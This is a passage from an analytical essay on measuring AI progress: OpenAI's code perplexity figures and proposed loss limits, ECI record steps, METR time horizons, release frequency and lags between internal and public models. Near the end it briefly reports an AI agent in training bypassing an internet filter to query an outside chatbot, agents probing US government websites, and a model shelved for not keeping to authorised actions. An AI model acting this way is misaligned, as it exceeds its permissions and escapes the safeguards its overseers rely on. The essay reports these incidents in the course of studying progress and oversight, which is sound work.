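| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
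| below 0.8 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | further major abilities, still unknown |

These small differences in loss add up over a long text. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 lowers it by 0.15 per token, so over 50 tokens the better model typically gives the actual text $e^{7.5}$, or about 1,800, times as much probability. These losses can't be compared with the 2.2 threshold Du and colleagues found, because loss depends heavily on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

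Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these values. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. The company can therefore predict roughly where its next model will be on the curve without knowing what it will be able to do.

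His most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. The change seemed sudden to people reading the thread partly because a proof is an all-or-nothing test and OpenAI changed models in one step. Someone who had tried every checkpoint between the two models might have seen the solutions appear gradually.

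The list of thresholds is also much weaker evidence than the experiment by Du and colleagues. They held the data, tokenizer and design fixed, while OpenAI's models differ in many ways, including post-training. Pachocki also matched abilities to loss values after the fact. The list is good evidence that models with lower loss have been stronger, but it doesn't establish that an ability appears at a particular loss value.

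### The break in February 2026

Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. From 2022 until February 2026, where the lines meet, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model.

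Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but less than one at the later rate. However, individual models' losses varied a lot around the earlier line. By March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, loss had already fallen 0.08 from GPT-3.5's, about as much as the line falls between 2022 and the break. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. He also notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5, which came out over a year later.

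The record therefore looks more like an early drop, a long plateau with one exception, and another drop. Plotting only the best loss so far would move some of the 2026 improvement back to early 2025, when GPT-4.5 came out. The factor of seven is a fair description of the two fitted lines, but it makes the period before 2026 sound more uniform than it was.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, although Free Press Journal reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's latest models. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous LessWrong user gw gives a similar but more detailed account. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while it accumulated computing power and ideas, then solved its pretraining problems and used everything at once. In support, gw cites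 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

This explanation fits the plateau well. If it is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either line. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about twice the rate before the break and a third of the rate after it. But gw doesn't claim to have proved the explanation, and AI's contribution could still be substantial. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated a recent speed-up at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI doing research. A backlog would eventually run out and the decline in loss would slow, whereas help from AI could sustain the decline. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which is happening.

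It is even harder to predict when loss will reach 0.70. Extending METR's line from 0.76 gives less than five months. The scaling law gives very different answers depending on the floor $E$, which nobody knows. With the invented value $\alpha=0.1$ and a floor of 0.3, the avoidable part of the loss would have to fall from 0.46 to 0.40. That takes about four times as much effective compute, or about a year of growth at 3.8x a year. With a floor of 0.6, the avoidable part would have to fall from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes about 110 times as much compute, or about three and a half years at the same rate.

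### Doubts about the measurement

Several people have questioned whether the graph shows real changes in pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out data. Testing every model on the same text removes some of the noise, since a difficult file is difficult for all of them, but it doesn't help if the sample happens to suit one model's training data better than another's.

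A change of tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, could matter more. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its graph may not correct for this. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. Each token then contains more information and is harder to predict, so a model that was equally good at predicting the code would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. A later model that scored 0.91 with the new tokenizer would have improved as much as one whose score fell to about 0.86 with the old one. An uncorrected change could therefore make the plateau look flatter than it was. It couldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

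The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible.

The graph also covers only code. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) warned in *Paloma* against assuming that a model's perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others. If OpenAI put much more code into its recent training data, loss on its codebase could fall quickly while predictions of medical or legal text improved much less. The same graph for a few other kinds of text would largely settle whether the improvement was general. Until someone publishes one, the break is good evidence that OpenAI's base models got better at code, but weaker evidence that pretraining in general sped up sevenfold.

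### Rising capability at nearly constant loss

GPT-5.2 can do far more than GPT-4 could, although the two have almost the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* is consistent with this. It finds that growth in the best ECI score across all companies accelerated by 90% in April 2024, in the middle of OpenAI's plateau in loss. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently driven by reasoning models.

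Loss doesn't capture this kind of progress because the test requires a model to predict the next token of an existing text immediately. A model that can reason for 20 pages before answering gets no benefit from that ability. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki lists among the metric's weaknesses that step-by-step reasoning drastically increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

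Pretraining can also improve while loss stays constant, because better methods let a laboratory reach the same loss with less computation or a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by 3x a year. At that rate, a laboratory could match an old model's loss after three years with about a twenty-seventh of the computation. Smaller models also cost less to run, which makes long reasoning and large amounts of reinforcement learning affordable. OpenAI may have made its base models cheaper during the plateau instead of better at prediction, though it hasn't confirmed this.

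Pachocki describes post-training as drawing out latent abilities that a base model already has. On this view, much of what GPT-5.2 could do was already present in GPT-4's base model in 2023, and OpenAI needed almost three more years to draw it out. The two versions of Qwen 2.5 described earlier show that post-training can make a very large difference. But it is a stretch to call an ability "latent" if the base model shows it once in a million attempts, and reinforcement learning on long tasks may teach some things that pretraining never did. OpenAI could test this by applying its current post-training to the original GPT-4 base model, but it doesn't appear to have published such an experiment.

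Progress came from at least two sources, pretraining and post-training, which advanced at different times. When pretraining stalled, post-training kept overall capability rising, so a smooth trend in capability can hide a stall in one of its sources. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again while its post-training continued to develop, which gives some reason to expect faster progress than either would produce alone.

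### A limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to publish their figures and also commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. As an example of a sufficient advance, he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

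Loss has some advantages for this purpose. Developers can predict it before a run and measure it throughout, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit. Tests of particular abilities come later and cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. A limit on loss also covers gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason but isn't sure it is the right metric. A limit on loss would also apply equally whether people or AI systems had done the research.

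Comparing scores between companies would be harder. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove much of the problem caused by different tokenizers. Developers would still need a common set of texts that none of them had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret from them while testing their unreleased models on it.

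The plateau is a more serious problem. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit just below GPT-4's loss, it would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably allowed most of OpenAI's other progress up to GPT-5.2, including its reasoning models. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow a second limit on what models can do after post-training, but developers would again have to choose tests for unknown abilities. Nobody can yet estimate the floor either, and close to it a small further fall in loss may bring a large gain in ability, so limits would have to be closer together as models approached it.

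OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the published figures and called perplexity a natural metric for limits. The proposal includes no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

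## What the record of releases shows about step size and pace

Few laboratories publish their loss, so outsiders mostly judge the pace of progress from the models that companies release. Releases have become much more frequent, but as the earlier comparison of yearly and monthly schedules showed, that alone isn't evidence of faster progress. The pace also depends on the size of each step:

$$\text{pace}=\frac{\text{average step size}}{\text{average release interval}}.$$

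Counting releases gives only the bottom half of the fraction.

### What counts as a release

The average interval between major models from OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 days in 2026, according to a chart that spread widely on X in September 2026. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, shared the chart and predicted that a new model would arrive every day by early 2027. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the chart and the prediction in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). It also made its own count for 2026 and found 14 flagship models from the two companies in 265 days, or one every 19 days.

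The same article says Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second. But Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the gaps between these versions were 57 and 60 days. A customer who used only Opus would have noticed no speed-up. The company's average fell because other models came out in between.

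Epoch AI publishes a list of models with their release dates and ECI scores, so the chart can be checked under several definitions. The counts below cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What counts as a release | 2023 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every model on the list | 7, one every 52 days | 18, one every 14 days |
| Every day on which a new model came out | 6, one every 61 days | 12, one every 20 days |
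| Every model that beat all earlier models from any company | 1 in the whole year | 4, one every 61 days |

The chart's figure for 2026 is close to the number of separate release days. Its figure for 2023 implies five releases, slightly fewer than Epoch's dates give. The difference may result from one or two judgement calls. For example, Epoch labels one version of GPT-4 Turbo "Nov 2023" but dates its release to January 2024. Counted by release days, the interval shrank by a factor of three instead of four, so the trend is real but its size depends on how releases are counted.

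Other definitions give still shorter intervals. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala counted 26 models from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2026 and 18 November, or one every 12 days. Its list includes small models such as GPT-5.4 mini. Any count also depends on whether Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model, are treated as one release or two.

Many releases aren't meant to raise the frontier. Google released three Gemini 4 models in nine days in November 2026. TecAdmin describes Carbon as the most capable, Neon as nearly as good but faster, and Hydrogen as the cheap everyday version. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. Customers may value such a price cut more than a slightly better flagship, but it doesn't raise the best score. The relevant steps for the public frontier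 are the models that set a new record.

### Record-setting steps on the ECI

The table lists every model that set a new ECI record from September 2024 to September 2026. Before o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record with a score of 130. The steps come from unrounded scores, except Astra's step, which is approximate because Epoch published Astra's score later than the others.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Step | Days since previous record |
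|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
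| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 167 | 4.5 | 86 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by 17 points in eight steps over 392 days. The average step was about 2.1 points and the average interval was 49 days, which gives a pace of about 16 points a year.

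The pace of any single step means very little. The record rose at a rate of 55 points a year from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, and at less than two points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for a recent model extends about three points in each direction, which is larger than most of the steps. Some of the smaller records may be due to luck on the benchmarks. These errors matter much less over eight steps, because the total depends only on the first and last scores.

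The largest steps, by a wide margin, were o1-mini and o1. They were only two of the 13 steps from June 2024 to June 2026, but together they raised the record by 12.7 points, 39% of the total rise in that period. OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. It scored slightly lower, at 135.8, but without o1-mini it would have raised the record by almost six points. All three models came from the same change in method: OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length before answering.

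This is the best evidence in the series for a jump, but its shape partly reflects how OpenAI chose to release the models. If OpenAI had held back its reasoning models until December, other companies' models would have raised the record to about 135 by then, and o1 would have added about 7.5 points in a day. If it had released a checkpoint every month from the summer onwards, the same research might have looked like six ordinary steps of about two points. The total gain over those six months would have been large in either case.

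Scores from different editions of the index are also hard to compare, because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but GPT-4 scores 122 instead of 126 in the edition used by Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI. The refit therefore roughly doubled the gap between these two models, from four points to eight, although neither model had changed. It may have stretched the top of the scale too. Globaia gives a later record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and leaves open whether this "November jump" is a one-off. That score is seven points above Astra's, which would be the biggest step of all if the two scores were comparable.

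Comparing Fable 5.2 with GPT-5, the scale's other fixed point, avoids mixing editions and gives a gain of 24 points in 459 days, or 19 points a year. Epoch's September trend predicted a record of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1. If the scales are roughly comparable, Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. This could be the start of faster growth, but a score this high would occasionally occur by chance even if the trend hadn't changed.

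### How far the best released model falls below the trend

Even if a laboratory improves its models at a constant rate, its customers see the improvement in steps. The size of each step depends on how often the laboratory releases models and how old each model is when it comes out.

Suppose the laboratory's internal frontier rises by $g$ points a year. It releases a model every $D$ years, and the release lag is $L$ years. On release day, customers get the ability the laboratory had $L$ years earlier, so they are $gL$ points behind. After a further $x$ years, they are $g(L+x)$ points behind. Since $x$ runs evenly from 0 to $D$ before the next release, the average shortfall is

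$$\frac{1}{D}\int_0^D g(L+x)\,dx=g\left(L+\frac{D}{2}\right).$$

If models improve by 15 points a year and there is no release lag, a release every 73 days leaves customers 1.5 points behind on average. A release every 18 days reduces that to 0.4 points, an improvement of about 1.1. A release lag of four months adds 5 points to the gap, however frequent the releases are. Shortening that lag by one month would help customers more than moving from a release every 73 days to one every 18.

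The 1.1 points are also a one-time gain. While the interval between releases is shrinking, the public frontier catches up a little with the internal one, so capabilities appear to grow slightly faster than they do. Spread over the three years from 2023 to 2026, the effect is less than 0.4 points a year. More frequent releases can therefore explain only a tiny part of the difference between the growth rates before and after 2024.

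The formula assumes equal intervals. Uneven ones make the shortfall a little larger, because a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Over the eight steps from GPT-5 to Astra, the best public model was on average 28 days past its release. With equal intervals, the average would have been 24.5 days, half the average interval.

A more important assumption is that $g$ doesn't depend on the releases. But a release brings in money for more chips, gives the company feedback from users, and shows competitors what is possible. If more frequent releases raised $g$ by one point a year, the extra progress would exceed the one-time gain after about 14 months. Releases probably affect the laboratory's own research less, since its staff can use a new model before customers do.

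### The time horizon

METR's time horizon gives a second record of the pace, in units that are easier to interpret than ECI points. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) collects METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column of the table shows the time between two models' releases, based on Epoch's dates, divided by the number of doublings in time horizon.

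| From | To | Change in time horizon | Time between releases | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| GPT-4 | o1 (December 2024) | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.4 months |
| o1 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3.0 months |

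METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months for models since 2019. Globaia gives 129 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023. Progress after o1 was clearly faster than in the 21 months before it, but the later doubling times are only slightly shorter than the one for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Starting the series at GPT-4 makes the acceleration look more dramatic because a slow period began there.

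The last row is also much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the true value were 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown. If it were 66 hours, the doubling time would be about six weeks, a very large speedup.

The uncertainty comes from how METR calculates the horizon. It fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point well, METR needs plenty of tasks the model can do and plenty that are too hard for it. In January 2026, METR went from 14 to 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The hardest take about 30 hours. Once a model can do many of these, few harder tasks remain for locating the 50% point.

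METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change a time horizon estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by April 2026 the best measured model had reached about 17. The choice of tasks affects shorter estimates too. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older task set, compared with about 3 hours on the current one.

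METR could solve this by adding longer tasks, but it would first have to pay people to do them. Lee reports that it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. It would be cheaper to use the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% success rate. This is much shorter than the 50% horizon, so it should stay within the range of METR's tasks for longer. It is also more relevant to companies that want to leave an agent unsupervised, since few would accept failure half the time.

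### A smooth acceleration or a few jumps

Both measures show faster progress since 2024, but they are much less informative about whether progress accelerated gradually or a few inventions raised ability in jumps.

Epoch AI compared a single straight line with two connected lines. The two lines fit better, with growth rising from 8.3 ECI points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the date of the change ranged from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up from 1.3x to 3.1x. The fit used only 17 record-setting models. Epoch AI didn't compare it with smooth exponential growth, so the result supports an acceleration but doesn't show that it began at a particular moment.

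In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the earlier part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. The best had separate straight lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a one-off jump up to the reasoning line, which was two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. To check that more frequent releases weren't creating the effect, Epoch repeated the test with straight lines drawn between successive records, and its main conclusions held.

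An invented example shows why such curves are hard to tell apart from the data. Suppose that growth rises steadily from 14 to 20 ECI points a year over two years. Now suppose instead that it stays at 14 points a year, but two inventions each add three points at once, after 12 months and after 21 months. The total gain is 34 points in both cases. After $t$ years, the smooth acceleration has added $1.5t^2$ points to what steady growth of 14 points a year would give, while the jumps have added 0, 3 or 6. The two curves are never more than about 1.5 points apart, and Epoch's uncertainty about a single recent model is twice that. Such a record would therefore be consistent with almost any number of small jumps, including none.

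Only a big jump stands out in the record of releases, and even the arrival of reasoning models isn't a clear case. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the start of the faster trend in METR's time horizons to around February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release its reasoning model o1-preview until September, and several models that don't reason step by step are on the faster trend too. This suggests that something else was already speeding up progress. But Epoch dated the change to October 2024, after o1-preview. Both analyses are reasonable, yet their dates differ by more than half a year, so the timing is weak evidence about the cause.

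The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one speedup may not independently confirm the other. Researchers choose benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do, so a shared flaw in measurement could affect both series. The post also compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale. A straight line on the ECI could be a curve on an equally reasonable scale.

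The shared flaw is only a possibility. There is better evidence that the acceleration was uneven across tasks. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. These results are too narrow to support a general claim that AI progress doubled in 2024.

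A more recent speed-up at Anthropic raises the same problem. METR fitted the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI and found that they rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 after. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio as 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz says one could argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the scores of newer, unreleased models rule this out.

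That may be too confident. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who think a one-time jump, perhaps from one bigger training run, fits the data as well as a continuing acceleration. Adding other companies' models to the fit lowers the ratio to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. Results from a few more models should help distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. After a one-time jump, growth should fall back towards 15 points a year from a higher starting point, whereas a lasting acceleration would keep it near 29 or higher.

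### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the size of a jump

People disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth or abrupt long before these measurements existed. In 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly on most measures, including benchmark scores and revenue. He argued that when many people are trying to build something valuable, a version that works very well usually comes after one that works slightly less well, so forecasters should extend existing trends unless they have a specific reason to expect a break.

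Yudkowsky didn't deny that some trends would be smooth, but he doubted that they would predict anything important. A graph of brain size over the last million years might look smooth, but no one could use it to predict when humans would land on the moon. Similarly, he thought people could look back after a sudden and dangerous advance in AI and find that perplexity had followed a smooth curve. The curve would have been useless as a warning unless someone had known in advance which point on it mattered.

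Christiano asked Yudkowsky for examples they could bet on. If abilities jump, it should be possible to name something measurable that will jump and that a believer in smooth progress would predict wrongly. Yudkowsky found this difficult because the milestones that had surprised him, such as GPT-3 becoming useful through prompting alone, were much easier to describe afterwards. This is a weakness in his position, since a theory that identifies jumps only in hindsight is hard to disprove. But this difficulty is also what one would expect if he is right that nobody knows where the important thresholds are.

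Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one question with a clear answer: whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky at at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, but only modestly, because both had thought it unlikely and his probability was only about twice Christiano's.

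The later record supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky, each on the question he cared about most. Christiano's approach works well for the ECI. A straight line fitted to the scores of record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 predicted 165.3 for the day OpenAI released Astra, which scored 167. Yudkowsky's objection applies better to particular abilities. OpenAI didn't know in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and the break in its loss curve shows that even the underlying trend can change direction.

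The research group AI Impacts studied the history of dozens of technologies and measured the size of jumps in years of earlier progress. If a measure had been growing by $g$ a year and then rose by $\Delta$ at once, the jump was $\Delta/g$ years. AI Impacts found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that were clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure.

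By this standard, the jumps in AI have been small. The step to o1 was 6.0 ECI points. That equals about nine months of progress at Epoch's pre-April 2024 rate of 8.3 points a year, or twelve months at its later estimate of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The steps to o1-mini and o1 together equaled about 18 months of progress at the earlier rate, but they took place in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the record ended up about a year ahead of the old trend. During the 2021 debate, one participant estimated that GPT-3 had been one to two years ahead on a standard perplexity test, a jump of similar size.

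A jump equal to a short period of progress can still be large when the trend is fast. If time horizons double every seven months, nine months of progress multiplies the length of task a model can handle by about 2.4. Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes later ones look smaller as progress speeds up. At 15 points a year, a step the size of o1 would count as only five months, even though the gain in ability would be the same and people would have no more time to prepare for it.

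## The best model inside a laboratory and the best model on sale

The record of releases covers only the models that companies decided to sell, and only from the dates they went on sale. A laboratory usually has a better model in progress, and sometimes it has a finished one that most customers never get. How well the record measures progress depends on how old the models on sale are and which models are missing from it.

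### Why companies hold models back

Testing a model before release can take months. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023, after evaluating it and trying to provoke harmful answers. The company also kept improving the model during that time, so the version customers got wasn't complete in August.

The cost of running a model also matters, because if it needs ten times as much computation per answer, the same chips can serve only a tenth as many customers. A laboratory can still use such a model for its own research, and it can run any model for longer than most customers would pay for. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that companies use their AIs with about 10,000 times more computation than outsiders do. The number is very rough, but the extra computation lets a laboratory get more out of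 a model than its customers can, even when both have the same weights.

Competition usually pushes companies to release early, but Anthropic once held a model back. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it. It began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

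A company can also keep a large model off the market and use it to help train a smaller one. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, found that it performed well, and kept it inside the company. According to the report, Anthropic used it to write training data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became much better without costing much more to run. Anthropic never confirmed this, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the training of 3.5 Sonnet had not involved any larger or more expensive model.

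The two accounts may not fully contradict each other. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Amodei's description of when the training happened fits the first. But his denial is the only statement from someone who certainly knew, so the story is weak evidence about what Anthropic did. The method itself works, as DeepSeek showed when it used R1 to train a much smaller Qwen model. A laboratory that uses it this way can sell customers some of the large model's ability at a lower price without releasing the large model.

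### How long the lags have been

Companies rarely announce when they finish a model, so the table mixes several kinds of evidence. For some models the first date is the end of training, and for others it is only the earliest date by which the model is known to have existed.

| Model | Inside the laboratory | On sale | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | trained in spring 2022 | March 2023 | about 10 to 12 months |
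| GPT-4 | trained by August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | trained between about January and April 2024 | June 2024 | about 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | existed by March 2026 | April 2026, to selected organisations | no general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | existed by 7 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026 | at least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | existed by September 2026 | withheld | no release |
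| Anthropic's "Model 2" | trained by July 2026 | unreleased on 5 November 2026 | at least 3 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 3" | trained by August or September 2026 | unreleased on 5 November 2026 | at least 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | trained by September or October 2026 | unreleased on 5 November 2026 | up to 2 months by then |

The dates for Models 2, 3 and 4 come from The Indian Express's report on METR's investigation at Anthropic. The model names are codenames that Anthropic gave METR for the investigation.

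Lags appear to have become shorter since GPT-4, but the table doesn't show by how much. The 27 days for Astra are counted from the day OpenAI announced its concerns about the model's cyber capabilities, and the model must have existed for some time before that. The unreleased models, on the other hand, may make the lags look longer than they are in practice. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as models that Anthropic released. Each pair may share a base model, in which case customers got a closely related model without a long delay.

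In those two pairs, the unreleased model scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public one on Anthropic's version of the ECI. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily far ahead of what customers have.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The gap was much larger in spring 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. The next model it released to everyone, Claude Opus 4.7, was weaker than Mythos Preview.

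Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview with a trend line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which had been improving by 13.6 points a year on its index. Opus 4.7, the model on general sale, was about 1.0 point above the line. Mythos Preview, which was available only to customers Anthropic had approved, was 5.8 points above it. At the old rate, that gap is about four months of progress. "The public frontier" could therefore mean either the best model anyone can buy or the best model available to any outside customer, including an approved bank.

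*Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, a LessWrong post, converts the rise in ECI score since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, which would take the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. No direct measurement supports this, since METR's longest tasks take people only about 30 hours. The improvement was clearly large, but the estimate in hours applies the conversion far outside the range where anyone has checked it.

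The earlier list of record-setting models does not include Mythos Preview. It goes from GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Claude Fable 5 in June, a gain of only 0.8 points. The list therefore doesn't show the biggest recent gain in Anthropic's own series, partly because the company restricted the model and partly because OpenAI's models had raised the record in the meantime.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

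OpenAI held back training as well as releases. The two-week pause it announced on 18 August covered reinforcement learning meant for deployment. The pause may have delayed GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI was also adding safeguards for that model's cyber capabilities, and it isn't clear from the dates which took longer.

A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

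On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1's planned release.

Customers therefore waited some weeks longer at most, if GPT-6.2 was at least as good as the model it replaced. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 was a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model already in development. If it was a separate model, customers got two steps of OpenAI's progress in one release. Either way, someone with only the launch dates would see 75 days between two versions of Astra and have no reason to suspect a pause or an unreleased model.

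### What METR found at Anthropic

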